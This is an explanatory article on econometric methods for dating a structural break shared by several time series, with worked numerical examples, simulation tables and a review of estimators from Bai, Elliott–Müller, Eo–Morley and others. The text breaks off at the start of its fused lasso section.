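# Estimating a Shared Break Date by Pooling Several Time Series

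## What is a break date, and why does one series date it poorly?

A time series is a quantity recorded at successive moments, such as a country's output each quarter. Econometricians call a lasting change in the level or trend of a series a structural break, and the time of the change is the break date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, looked for a break in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that growth in the best score sped up in April 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from March 2023 to August 2024. A seventeen-month interval is not unusual when the only evidence is one noisy series. If several series changed at the same moment, estimating one date from all of them jointly, which econometricians call pooling, can make the interval much narrower. How much narrower depends on why the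 estimate from a single series is imprecise.

The easiest case to study is a level shift, in which a series fluctuates around one mean up to the break date and around another afterwards. Epoch AI's break is a slope change, in which a trend line bends without jumping, and slope changes follow somewhat different rules. For a level shift, k0 is the true break date (the last period before the change), k-hat is its estimate, δ (delta) is the size of the jump, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, meaning the fluctuations unrelated to the break. A confidence interval is a range of dates that a fixed procedure computes from the data, and its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains k0. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage, but intervals for break dates often don't.

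### Least squares on ten points

An invented series has ten observations: 4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8. The true mean is 4 in the first five periods and 7 in the last five, so k0 is 5 and δ is 3. The rest is noise with σ of about 1.

Someone who sees only the ten numbers can estimate the break date by testing every candidate from period 1 to period 9. If the break came after period 1, the mean is 4 before it and 6 after it. Subtracting from each observation the mean on its own side, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 24. The same calculation gives a total for each of the other candidates, and the least-squares break estimator is the candidate date with the smallest total.

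| Break after period | Mean before | Mean after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 (true date) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 22.2 |

The minimum falls at period 4, one period too early, because the noise in the fifth observation happened to be +2. This put the observation at 6, nearer to the new mean than to the old one.

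Epoch AI ran the same kind of search but fitted a bent line instead of two means. It tried 5,000 candidate dates on the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends plotting that sum against the candidate date. A sharp V means that the data pin down the date well. In Hansen's example, quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011, the plot for the variance of growth had a sharp V in late 1983, while the plot for the equation used to forecast growth had only an ill-defined minimum at the end of 1980.

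### Why a longer record does not help

Suppose the ten points were in the middle of a record of a thousand. The analyst would then know the two means, 4 and 7, almost exactly, and might expect to date the break correctly.

Observations from the distant past or future would not help us choose between a break after period 4 and a break after period 5. Every observation except the fifth lies on the same side of the break in both cases, so it contributes the same error to both totals. The fifth observation's squared distance is 4 from the old mean and 1 from the new one, so a break after period 4 still gives a total that is lower by 3.

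The same reasoning gives a general formula. With the means known, placing the break ℓ periods too early changes the sum of squared errors by

ℓδ² − 2δ × (the sum of the last ℓ noise terms before the break).

For one period in the example that is 9 − 12 = −3, as before. If the date is too late, the noise terms are those just after the break and the minus becomes a plus. The first term rises steadily with distance from the true date, and the second is a random walk, a running total of chance movements. So the error of the estimate, k-hat minus k0, is the position of the lowest point of a random walk that starts from zero at the true date and drifts upwards on both sides. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, gives this as the limiting distribution for a single series, the one the error approaches as the record grows.

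At ℓ steps from the true date, the drift has added ℓδ², while the random part has a standard deviation of 2δσ√ℓ. The two are equal at ℓ = 4σ²/δ². Noise can therefore move the lowest point away from the true date by a distance proportional to σ²/δ², which does not depend on T, the length of the record. If δ equals σ and the noise is normal, the date just before the true one has a smaller sum of squares than the true date 31% of the time.

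An estimator is consistent if its chance of missing the true value by more than any given margin goes to zero as data accumulate. For a level shift in one series, k-hat is not consistent. Its error does not grow with T, but it does not shrink to zero either. The break fraction k-hat/T is consistent. *Estimation of Models with One Structural Change*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, puts the error at the order of 1/δ² in periods and 1/(Tδ²) as a fraction of the sample. An error of five periods is 5% of a record of 100 and 0.5% of a record of 1,000, but in monthly data the date is still five months off. Casini and Perron (2018), in their survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, draw the same contrast for regressions with several breaks, and note that only the data near a break matter for inference about its date.

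Sampling the same years more often doesn't date the break more precisely. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, point out that an interval on monthly data contains about three times as many periods as one on quarterly data, and so spans about the same calendar time. For a growth rate, going from quarters to months divides the jump by three, and hence δ² by nine, but divides σ² only by three, so each month carries a third as much information about the break date as a quarter does.

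### The 7, 11, 20 rule

An analyst needs the random walk's exact distribution to compute an interval for the break date. For a break of fixed size, that distribution depends on the distribution of the noise, which is rarely known. Analysts therefore usually study breaks that shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that they remain easy to detect. When the break is small, many noise terms accumulate before the drift outweighs them, and their sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of the individual terms. The error in the estimated date, multiplied by δ²/σ², then follows one fixed distribution. The ratio δ²/σ² is the dating information in the series, and it measures how strongly the data fix the date.

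Bai simulated that distribution with 100,000 draws. The scaled error lay within 7 of zero about 90% of the time, within 11 about 95% and within 20 about 99%. So the interval reaches 7, 11 or 20 times σ²/δ² on either side of k-hat:

| Size of the jump | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = σ | ±7 periods | ±11 periods | ±20 periods |
| δ = σ/2 | ±28 periods | ±44 periods | ±80 periods |

Halving the jump makes the interval four times as wide. On monthly data, a jump half the size of the noise gives a 95% interval more than seven years long. The errors also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an occasional estimate can be far from the true date. The 99% interval is 1.8 times as wide as the 95% interval, compared with about 1.3 times under a normal distribution.

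The multipliers are approximations. Hansen's slides list 7.7 for 90% and 11.0 for 95%, from a continuous-time version of the distribution. If the noise is correlated from one period to the next, σ² has to be the long-run variance, which accounts for that correlation. In simulations reported in the University of Washington notes, the estimated dates scattered more widely as the noise became more persistent.

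The rule works fairly well on the ten invented points, though their jump is large, at three times the noise. The fit at period 4 gives δ = 3 and σ² = 0.75, so the 95% half-width is 11 × 0.75/9, or about 0.9 of a period. Rounded outwards, the interval runs from period 3 to period 5 and just includes the true date.

### What happens when the break is small

When jumps are smaller, the standard confidence interval contains the true date less often than it should. Bai simulated 5,000 samples of 100 periods each, with jumps drawn at random between −σ and σ. The nominal 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the true date in 64%, 72% and 81% of the samples.

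In *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break* (2004; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2007), Elliott and Müller trace the failure to the rule's assumption that the break certainly exists and only its exact position is uncertain. When the jump is small, a chance run of high or low values far from the true date can look more like a break than the real one does, and k-hat can land almost anywhere. The estimated δ also tends to be too large, because minimising the squared errors picks the split at which the two means differ most (with a weight for the lengths of the two sides). Since δ enters the rule squared, this overestimate makes the interval too short when the jump is small and the interval should be long.

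Their remedy is to build the set of plausible dates one date at a time:

1. Assume that the break happened at a given date, and fit a mean on each side of it.
2. Take the residuals, which are what the two means leave unexplained, and add them up along each side. If the assumed date is right they are pure noise and the running totals stay near zero. If it is wrong, one side contains a jump that the fit has ignored, and its running total wanders off before it returns.
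3. Square the running totals, sum them, and scale the sum by the length of each side and the variance of the noise. For a 95% set, keep the date if the result is below 0.745.

Statisticians call this inverting a test. The set consists of every date that the test does not reject. Because the fit accounts for any jump at the assumed date, the size of the true break does not affect the coverage. Elliott and Müller's simulations, with 100 periods, a break in the middle and a nominal level of 95%, support this. The second column gives the share of samples in which a standard test detected any break.

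| δ/σ | Break detected | Standard interval: coverage | Average length | Elliott–Müller set: coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 70% | 54 | 95% | 78 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 89% | 32 | 95% | 42 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 94% | 16 | 95% | 22 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 96% | 10 | 95% | 15 |

At 0.8 the break is nearly always detectable, yet the standard interval still misses its date more often than it should.

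The Elliott–Müller sets are wider than the standard intervals, partly because a set has to be wide to be reliable when the data contain little information about the date. But they are still wider at 1.6, where the standard interval already covers well. The test divides its power among breaks at every other date. An assumed date only a few periods off misplaces only a few observations, which hardly change the running total of a long segment, so the test doesn't reject dates near the true one. The number of these dates even grows with the sample. In simulations by Eo and Morley with δ equal to σ, the average Elliott–Müller set lengthened from 30 periods to 39 as the sample went from 100 to 300, while the standard interval stayed at 23. The sets can also split into separate pieces, or be empty if the series has several large breaks. For Hansen's forecasting equation, the standard 90% interval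 ran from 1979 to 1982, while the Elliott–Müller interval ran from 1981 to 2011 and excluded the least-squares date. Hansen advises computing both.

Eo and Morley invert a different test, the likelihood ratio test, which compares the fit at each date with the fit at the best date. If σ is known and the noise is normal, the statistic is the sum of squared errors at a date minus the sum at the best date, all divided by σ². A date stays in the 95% set if its statistic is at most 7.35 (5.94 for 90%, 10.59 for 99%). On the ten invented points, with σ equal to 1, the 95% set is periods 4 and 5. The 99% set adds periods 3 and 6.

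For a clear level shift, this set is shorter than the standard interval. Eo and Morley derive an expected length of about 12σ²/δ² at 95% confidence, compared with 22σ²/δ² for the standard interval. In their simulations with 100 periods and δ equal to σ, the set averaged 18 periods and contained the true break date 96% of the time, while the standard interval averaged 23 periods and contained it 90% of the time.

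Other comparisons of the methods are less favorable. Casini and Perron write that the likelihood-ratio sets cover the true break date more often than they need to and are longer on average than the standard intervals. Chang and Perron (2015), in *A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals*, found that Elliott and Müller's method had by far the most accurate coverage but produced much longer intervals, and that the remaining methods performed similarly.

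Part of the disagreement probably comes from the treatment of small breaks. With δ at 0.4σ, Eo and Morley report an average length of 58 periods for their likelihood-ratio sets and 94 for the standard interval. But their standard intervals average 166 periods in samples of 100 when there is no break, so they seem to run past the ends of the data. In Elliott and Müller's nearly identical experiment, the standard interval averaged 54 periods rather than 94. The likelihood-ratio set therefore looks clearly better when the break is large, and about as long as the standard interval, with far better coverage, when the break is small. However, both expected lengths are multiples of σ²/δ², so neither method will date a small break closely from one series.

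## Why does adding series narrow the interval for a shared date?

Adding a second series with the same break narrows the confidence interval for the break date, but lengthening the record does not. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) showed in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* that the interval's width is inversely related to the number of series that share the date. If the series are equally informative and their noise is unrelated, the interval is half as wide with two series as with one, and a tenth as wide with ten.

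Econometricians call a break that occurs at the same date in several series a common break. Only the date has to be the same, and the jumps can differ in size and direction. Bai gives the example of an oil price shock, which affects growth differently in countries that import oil and countries that export it.

### Adding two error curves

Series A, the ten invented observations from the previous section (4, 5, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8), had its smallest sum of squared errors at period 4, one period before the true date. Suppose the true mean of a second series, B, fell from 9 to 6 at the same time, and its observations were 9, 8, 10, 9, 9, 8, 6, 5, 7, 6. The sixth observation, 8, happened to be nearer the old mean than the new one, so the break date estimated from series B alone is period 6, one period too late.

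| Break after period | Squared errors, A | Squared errors, B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 45.9 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5 (true date) | 8.0 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 21.4 | 11.7 | 33.1 |
| 8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 40.9 |
| 9 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 43.1 |

Pooling means adding the curves and choosing the date with the smallest total, which here is the true one. Period 4 fits series A well only because of one unlucky observation. Series B has no such observation in period 5. Its value there, 9, fits the old mean well and the new mean badly, so its curve is much higher at period 4 than at period 5. Series A provides evidence against period 6 in the same way. The noise shifts the two curves in different directions, while the break lowers both around the same date.

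For any number of series, first divide each curve by that series' own noise variance. With the means known, placing the break ℓ periods too early then changes the total by

ℓD − 2 × (the sum over all series of δ/σ times the last ℓ noise terms before the break, in units of σ),

where D = δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … + δ_N²/σ_N².

Econometricians call a set of N series observed over the same periods a panel, and D is the dating information in the whole panel. The total across the series is again a random walk with an upward drift. After ℓ steps, the drift has added ℓD. If the series are independent, the variances of their noise add, so the random part has a standard deviation of 2√(ℓD). The drift's contribution equals this standard deviation at ℓ = 4/D.

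Pooling N series narrows the interval for a shared date by a factor of N, whereas averaging N noisy measurements usually reduces the error only by a factor of √N. At a fixed distance from the true date, pooling increases the ratio of drift to noise by a factor of √N. That ratio also grows with the square root of the distance, so N series reach at a distance of one period the ratio that a single series reaches at N periods.

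Dividing by each series' noise variance matters because adding a noisy series without this weighting can make the interval wider. Suppose two series both jump by 1, with noise variances of 1 and 9. Their combined dating information is 1 + 1/9, or about 1.1. If an analyst adds the raw curves instead, Bai's formula for that case gives (1 + 1)²/(1 + 9) = 0.4, which is less than the 1 that the first series provides alone.

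### One, four and ten series

The interval follows the same rule as for a single series, with D in place of δ²/σ². It extends 7/D periods on either side of k-hat for 90% confidence, 11/D for 95% and 20/D for 99%. The last column of the table gives the chance that the period just before the true date fits better than the true date, assuming normal noise and known means.

| Series, each with δ = σ | D | 90% | 95% | 99% | Neighbour fits better |
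|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±7 | ±11 | ±20 | 31% |
| 4 | 4 | ±1.75 | ±2.75 | ±5 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | ±0.7 | ±1.1 | ±2 | 6% |

A break date is a whole period, so Bai rounds the ends of his intervals outwards, and they always contain at least three periods. A series whose jump is half the standard deviation of its noise contributes only a quarter as much as one whose jump equals the standard deviation. In monthly data, using ten series with the smaller jump instead of one shortens the 95% interval from more than seven years to about nine months.

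The width of the interval depends on the size of the jumps as well as the number of series. A single series with δ equal to 2σ has dating information of 4, as much as four series with δ equal to σ. Nine series with jumps of σ/3 add up to only 1. Someone who can add only a few series should look for those with the largest jumps relative to their noise. The direction of a jump doesn't matter because the formula squares it. When the series are of equal quality, each one added shortens the interval by a smaller percentage than the one before, from 50% for the second series to 9% for the eleventh.

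Eo and Morley checked the halving by simulating two unrelated series over 300 periods. When only one series jumped by σ, the standard 95% interval averaged 24.0 periods. When both jumped by σ at the same date, it averaged 12.9 periods and contained the true date 95% of the time. Their likelihood-ratio set also halved, from 16.2 periods to 8.1, with 98% coverage.

Bai's simulations with jumps between −σ and σ, in which the interval from one series had poor coverage, point to a second benefit. Adding series made the interval both shorter and more reliable:

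| Series | Median length of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 periods | 72% |
| 5 | 13 periods | 89% |
| 10 | 7 periods | 93% |
| 20 | 5 periods | 98% |

Going from one series to five shortened the interval by a factor of three, not five, but the interval for one series was too short. The average δ²/σ² in this experiment is one third, and for one series with that value the rule gives a length of 66 periods. The standard interval is unreliable when the dating information is small. In a panel only the total has to be large, so twenty series together can have a reliable interval even if none of them would have one alone.

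### Why not average the separate dates?

An analyst could instead estimate a date from each series and average the estimates. With N independent, equally informative series, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of N, whereas joint estimation divides it by N. With four series, averaging halves the error and joint estimation cuts it to a quarter.

The curve of squared error for a break date is a jagged V, and a date some way from the minimum may fit almost as well. Averaging the separate estimates ignores these near-ties because it uses only the position of each minimum. For many other quantities this loses nothing, since the curves are smooth parabolas and the lowest point of their sum is a weighted average of their separate lowest points. In the example, series A fits nearly as well at period 5 as at period 4, and series B nearly as well at 5 as at 6. Period 5 is the only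 date that fits both series well, and the sum of the curves reflects this. The average of 4 and 6 is also 5, but only because the two errors happened to be equal and opposite.

Averaging the separate dates does worse when some series have no break. A third invented series, C, fluctuates around 5 throughout: 5, 6, 4, 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 7. The least-squares estimator always returns a date, and for C it returns period 9 because the last observation happens to be high. The average of the three dates is now 6.3, but the pooled estimate stays at period 5, where the total squared error is 23.2, compared with 48.0 at period 9.

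Bai advises against averaging the estimated dates because the estimate from a series without a break can fall anywhere in the record. If half the series in a panel of 100 periods break at period 80 and the other half don't break, the dates from the unbroken half will average about 50. The overall average will then stay near 65 even as the analyst adds more series.

Including a series without a break in joint estimation widens the interval only slightly. If the mean of that series were known, it would add neither drift nor noise to the total. When Eo and Morley added an unrelated series of this kind to one with a break, the average length of the standard interval rose only from 22.9 periods to 24.0. However, they assumed that the analyst knew which series had the break.

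Adding many series with little or no break may not narrow the interval, because the analyst has to estimate all their means, and the errors accumulate. In *Dating the Break in High-dimensional Data*, Wang and Shao (2020) study panels with so many series, and such small jumps, that these errors dominate. In such panels, a longer record dates the break more precisely because it improves the estimates of the means. The length of the record is therefore irrelevant only when the record is already long enough to estimate the means accurately.

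### How the 1998 method works

Real series seldom fluctuate independently around two fixed means. This quarter's output depends on last quarter's, and one country's output may help predict another's. Bai and colleagues therefore use a system of regressions, one for each series, and look for a single date at which the coefficients change. They applied this method to output growth in three European countries and to the growth of US consumption, investment and output.

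The explanatory variables can be stationary (fluctuating around a fixed level), follow a deterministic trend, or be integrated (accumulating shocks as a random walk does). Integrated variables matter because many economic series wander without returning to a fixed level. Two such series can still be cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them is stationary. Casini and Perron point out that the method can also date a change in that relationship.

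A common choice of system is a vector autoregression, in which recent values of all the series predict each one. Estima's *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a set of programs that replicates the European results, fits this system without a break, then refits it for every candidate date with an extra variable that is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards. The variable's coefficient in each equation is the jump in that equation's intercept. The programs repeat the search for different numbers of lags and keep the combination of date and lags that scores best on a criterion that penalises extra coefficients.

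The method compares candidate dates by their quasi-likelihood, which is the probability of the data calculated as if the noise were normal. When the noise has the same covariance matrix throughout, the quasi-likelihood is highest at the date where the covariance matrix of the residuals has the smallest determinant. For unrelated series, that determinant is close to the product of the residual variances. Minimising it is then nearly the same as dividing each series' error curve by its noise variance and minimising the sum, so the method applies the right weights automatically.

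When noise may be correlated across series, the dating information for a shift in intercepts is δ′Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is now the list of jumps and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The half-width is still the critical value divided by the dating information. If the noise is uncorrelated across series, Σ is diagonal and the expression reduces to D. Correlation can make the dating information larger or smaller than D.

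The search for a break date also provides a test of whether there is a break at all, which an analyst will usually want to know first. For a single series, according to the University of Washington notes, the least-squares date is also the date with the largest F statistic for a difference between the two means. The analyst can test whether this statistic is too large to be due to chance. Since the largest of many statistics is often high by chance, the critical value has to be higher than for a date fixed in advance. Casini and Perron trace this approach to Quandt in 1960 and its general theory to Andrews in 1993. A significant result in a system is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't establish that every series changed at the same time.

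The 1998 method also allows every coefficient to change at the break, including those on past values. Estima's notes suggest that this is probably too flexible to be useful. With three series and one lag, a break in the intercepts adds three coefficients, while a full break adds twelve. The extra coefficients give the system more ways to fit chance patterns at a wrong date.

### Several breaks, and breaks in the noise

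*Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions* (Qu and Perron, 2007) extends the theory to systems with several breaks. Each break can affect some or all of the equations and can change the coefficients, the covariance matrix of the noise, or both.

Their equations can also have different explanatory variables. The 1998 proofs used the same variables in every equation, which let an analyst estimate the coefficients without knowing the covariance matrix. Qu and Perron's *Supplement to "Estimating and Testing Structural Changes in Multivariate Regressions"* (2007) explains that when the variables differ, the estimates of the coefficients and the covariance matrix depend on each other. Their algorithm therefore alternates between the two. It also avoids testing every combination of dates by fitting the possible segments and then searching for the best way to join them.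 A record of 100 periods has only 5,050 possible segments, compared with 156,849 ways to place three breaks. However, the framework excludes the integrated explanatory variables that Bai and colleagues allowed.

If the breaks are far apart, the interval for each is computed as if there were no other breaks, because only the data near a break help to date it. In Eo and Morley's simulations of one 300-period series with two jumps of σ, the standard intervals averaged 24 and 25 periods, about the same as for a single jump, and each contained its true date 95% of the time.

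A change in noise variance can also help date a break, and the quasi-likelihood uses this information, unlike ordinary least squares. Eo and Morley simulated a series whose mean changed by 0.5 at the same time as its noise variance fell from 1 to 0.5. Qu and Perron's 95% interval averaged 32 to 36 periods, depending on the length of the series. If the noise variance had stayed at 1, the change in mean alone would give an interval of 88 periods.

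Those shorter intervals are less reliable than they look, since they contained the true date only 84% to 91% of the time. When only the variance changed, from 1.5 to 0.5, coverage was 73% to 75% and hardly improved as the record grew from 100 periods to 300. The likelihood-ratio set contained the true date in 96% or 97% of those samples and was little more than half as long, so it is the better choice when only the variance changes.

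## Which estimators find a common break in a panel of many series, and how exact are they?

The 1998 system method suits a handful of series because it estimates a covariance for every pair. With 100 series, the covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries, too many to estimate well from most records. For large panels, Bai leaves out the correlations and adds up the error curves of the individual series. When enough series break together, the resulting estimate is very likely to be the exact break date.

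### One break in many series

In Bai's model, the mean of series i jumps by δᵢ after k0. The noise may be correlated over time. The model assumes it is independent between series, but weak correlation between them does not affect the main result. The estimator is the date k that minimizes the total S₁(k) + … + S_N(k), where Sᵢ(k) is the sum of squared errors of series i, as in the earlier example with the invented series A and B.

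Bai proves that the probability of k-hat being exactly k0 goes to one as N grows, provided that

(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)/√N → ∞.

The sum of the squared jumps has to grow faster than the square root of the number of series, but each series can stay as short as ten periods. In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, a review for applied economists, Boldea and Hall (2025) draw the same contrast with single series, where in general only the break fraction can be estimated consistently.

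The result holds even if only one observation follows the break. In a single series, an unusual last observation could easily be noise. In a panel, the same accident would have to happen in many independent series at once. (A one-off shock that hit every series in the last period would still look like a break, which is one reason why independence matters.)

Suppose that a panel covers ten periods and breaks after period 9. Placing the break after period 8 groups the ninth observation with the tenth, which raises the expected squared error of each series by δᵢ²/2. With normal noise of variance 1, the gap between the totals at periods 8 and 9 has

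- a mean of (δ₁² + … + δ_N²)/2, and
- a standard deviation of √(2.2N + 2(δ₁² + … + δ_N²)).

The term 2.2N comes from estimating the means, and every series adds to it whether or not it breaks. The squared jumps therefore have to outgrow the noise from all N series, which is why Bai's condition contains √N.

Not every series needs to break, because the condition concerns only the total. If the jumps have a fixed size, the number of series that break has to grow faster than √N. When the panel grows from 100 series to 10,000, that number has to rise more than tenfold, but it need not rise a hundredfold. In the ten-period example, if 20 of 100 series jump by 2σ and the rest don't change, the gap averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 20, and period 8 fits better than period 9 about 2% of the time.

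Bai simulated panels of ten periods with 1, 10, 20 and 100 series, drawing the jumps at random between −2σ and 2σ. When the break came after period 5, the estimates were widely scattered with one series but all fell on the true date with 100. He found the same improvement when the break came after period 9. For that break, the formulas above give a gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 2.2 for a typical single series, and a gap of 67 with a standard deviation of 22 for 100 series.

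A second theorem weakens the condition on the jumps. The sum of their squares only has to grow to infinity, however slowly, provided the record is long enough relative to the number of series to estimate the means accurately (formally, N × log(log T)/T → 0).

### How reliable are the intervals?

A real panel has a limited number of series, so analysts still need a confidence interval. The previous section gave Bai's results for 95% intervals, with 100 periods, a break in the middle and jumps drawn between −σ and σ. His 90% intervals behaved similarly. He also replaced the normal noise with skewed (chi-square) and heavy-tailed (Student's t) noise, each with five degrees of freedom.

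| Series | Median length, normal noise | Coverage, normal noise | Coverage, skewed noise | Coverage, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 periods | 63.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 82.9% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 15 | 5 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.5% |

Coverage reaches the nominal 90% at ten series and then exceeds it, because Bai's rounding makes the interval at least three periods long and with 20 series it is often already that short. The shape of the noise makes little difference here because the estimated date depends on sums over many series, which are close to normal.

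### Giving noisy series less weight

Without weights for each series' noise variance, the dating information is

A = (Σδᵢ²)² / Σδᵢ²σᵢ²,

where Σ means the sum over all series. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that A is never larger than D, the information with weights, and the two are equal if all the series are equally noisy. In the earlier example with noise variances of 1 and 9, the 95% half-width is 27.5 periods without weights and 9.9 with them.

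The variances are unknown in practice, so Bai offers two ways to estimate the weights. One is feasible weighted least squares. The analyst first finds k-hat without weights and computes each series' noise variance as Sᵢ(k-hat)/(T − 2), then divides each curve by its variance and searches again. On the invented series A and B, the first step gives period 5 and variances of 1.0 and 0.9. The weighted totals are then 20.2 at period 4, 16.0 at period 5 and 18.9 at period 6, so the estimate stays at period 5.

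The other way is quasi-maximum likelihood. For each candidate date, it estimates every series' variance separately before and after the break, and minimises

k × Σ log(variance before) + (T − k) × Σ log(variance after).

The logarithm gives a 10% reduction in variance the same weight whether the series is noisy or quiet. In large samples, this estimator dates a break in means as precisely as the two-step method does.

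Dividing the observations themselves by a different standard deviation on each side of the break is riskier because it can remove the break. In Bai's example, the mean and standard deviation of a series both double, so dividing the later observations by two leaves no break. The two-step method avoids this because it uses one variance per series for the whole record.

### Which series broke?

Since the theorem does not require every series to break, an analyst may want to know which ones did. Bai suggests splitting each series at the estimated common date and applying a Chow test, which checks whether the means on the two sides differ by more than chance would explain. In a large panel, one series hardly affects the estimated date, so the analyst can treat the date as fixed in advance and use the ordinary critical values. In a smaller panel, the analyst can estimate the date from the other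 N − 1 series and test the one left out.

In the invented example, pooling series A and B puts the break at period 5. Series C, which has no break, averages 4.8 up to that period and 5.4 afterwards. Its Chow statistic is 0.9, below the 5% critical value of 3.84 (5.3 with only ten observations). Pooling series B and C puts the break at period 6, one period late. The statistic for series A at that date is 8.3, so the test still detects its break.

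With many series, some will pass by chance. At the 5% level, about five of every hundred unbroken series will appear to have changed.

### When is the date exact?

Bai's first theorem covers panels in which the total squared jump grows quickly. Bhattacharjee, Banerjee and Michailidis (2017), in *Common change point estimation in panel data*, work out what happens in general. They assume that T × Σδᵢ²/N → ∞, meaning that the signal in the average series grows with the length of the record. The error in periods is then of the order of 1/Σδᵢ², which leads to three cases:

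| Total squared jump as the panel grows | Error of the date, in periods | Break fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Zero, with probability going to one | Found |
| Settles at a constant | Bounded, but does not vanish | Found |
| Shrinks to zero | Grows without limit | Still found |

In the last case, the estimator cannot recover the date itself, but it can recover the date's position relative to the whole record. A single series with a fixed jump belongs to the middle case.

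Neither this assumption nor the condition in Bai's first theorem implies the other. If a panel stays ten periods long while the number of series grows, and every series jumps by σ, T × Σδᵢ²/N stays at ten times σ², so the assumption fails but Bai's theorem applies. If the total squared jump grows very slowly and there are many more periods than series, the assumption can hold when Bai's theorem doesn't apply. The assumption is weaker than the conditions of Bai's second theorem, so the 2017 result extends that theorem.

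An analyst with one panel can't observe which case applies, because each is a limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that adapts the interval to the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a case. The dating information D roughly indicates how close a panel is to the exact case. With known means, normal noise and a D of 20, each neighbouring date fits better than the true one 1.3% of the time, so the estimate is exact about 97% of the time. D reaches 20 with 20 series that jump by σ, or with about 60 whose jumps are spread evenly between −σ and σ.

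In the middle case, the limiting distribution also depends on how the information is divided among the series. If many small jumps make up the total, the distribution is the one behind Bai's intervals, whatever the noise in each series looks like. If a few series have large jumps, it also depends on the shape of their noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that Bai's derivation lacks an assumption that rules this out. His setup makes every jump shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which appears to imply that assumption, so the disagreement may be mostly about presentation. Either way, the reassuring results for skewed and heavy-tailed noise come from panels in which no series dominated.

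Their comparison of least squares with full maximum likelihood, which uses the actual distribution of the data, includes a case where least squares fails. Suppose each series consists of counts that are set to zero with some probability and otherwise follow a Poisson distribution. If that probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while the Poisson mean rises from 2 to 3, the overall mean stays at 1. Least squares then cannot detect the break because the mean does not change, but maximum likelihood still can. Maximum likelihood is generally at least as precise as least squares, but unless the data are normal it needs a stronger signal: √T × Σδᵢ²/N must go to infinity, where δᵢ now stands for the change in the parameters.

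### Several common breaks

A long record may contain more than one common break. Bai's simplest approach finds them one at a time. The analyst searches the whole panel as if there were a single break, splits the record at the estimate and searches each part. The second break is whichever of the two new candidates reduces the squared error more, and the process repeats. The first search finds the break that explains the most squared error, which is not necessarily the earliest and depends on the size of the jumps and the time between breaks. The number of fits grows only in proportion to T.

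Searching for all the breaks together takes more computation. Baltagi, Feng and Wang (2024) write in *Nonstationary Heterogeneous Panels with Multiple Structural Changes* that the computation needed to try every combination of m dates grows as T to the power m. They recommend dynamic programming, the segment-joining method described earlier for systems of regressions.

*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) provides this method in xtbreak, a command for the statistics program Stata. The number of operations grows as T², however many breaks there are. To choose the number of breaks, xtbreak first tests for one break against none. If it finds one, it splits the record there and tests each part for another, stopping when no test is significant. The command also allows for common factors in the noise.

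xtbreak has two features that matter for short panels. It requires a minimum share of the record between breaks and at both ends, with critical values for shares from 5% to 25%. At 15%, a record of 20 periods can't have a break in its last three periods (other than at the very start of them), so the command gives up the ability to date a change from a single new observation. Its statistical theory also assumes that T is large and N even larger.

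Repeated testing can find too many breaks, and Boldea and Hall note that the estimated number does not converge to the true number as the sample grows unless the significance level shrinks. For a search that allows up to five breaks, they suggest testing each at the 1% level, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. Information criteria, which penalise each additional break, are an alternative, but the usual advice on choosing between them can be reversed in panels. In Bai's preliminary analysis of short panels, the Akaike criterion selected the right number of breaks as N grew, while the stricter Bayesian criterion did not.

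### The fused lasso

The fused lasso gives each period its own coefficients instead of comparing sets of dates. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on every change in the coefficients from one period to the next. The penalty sets most of the changes to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the estimated breaks.

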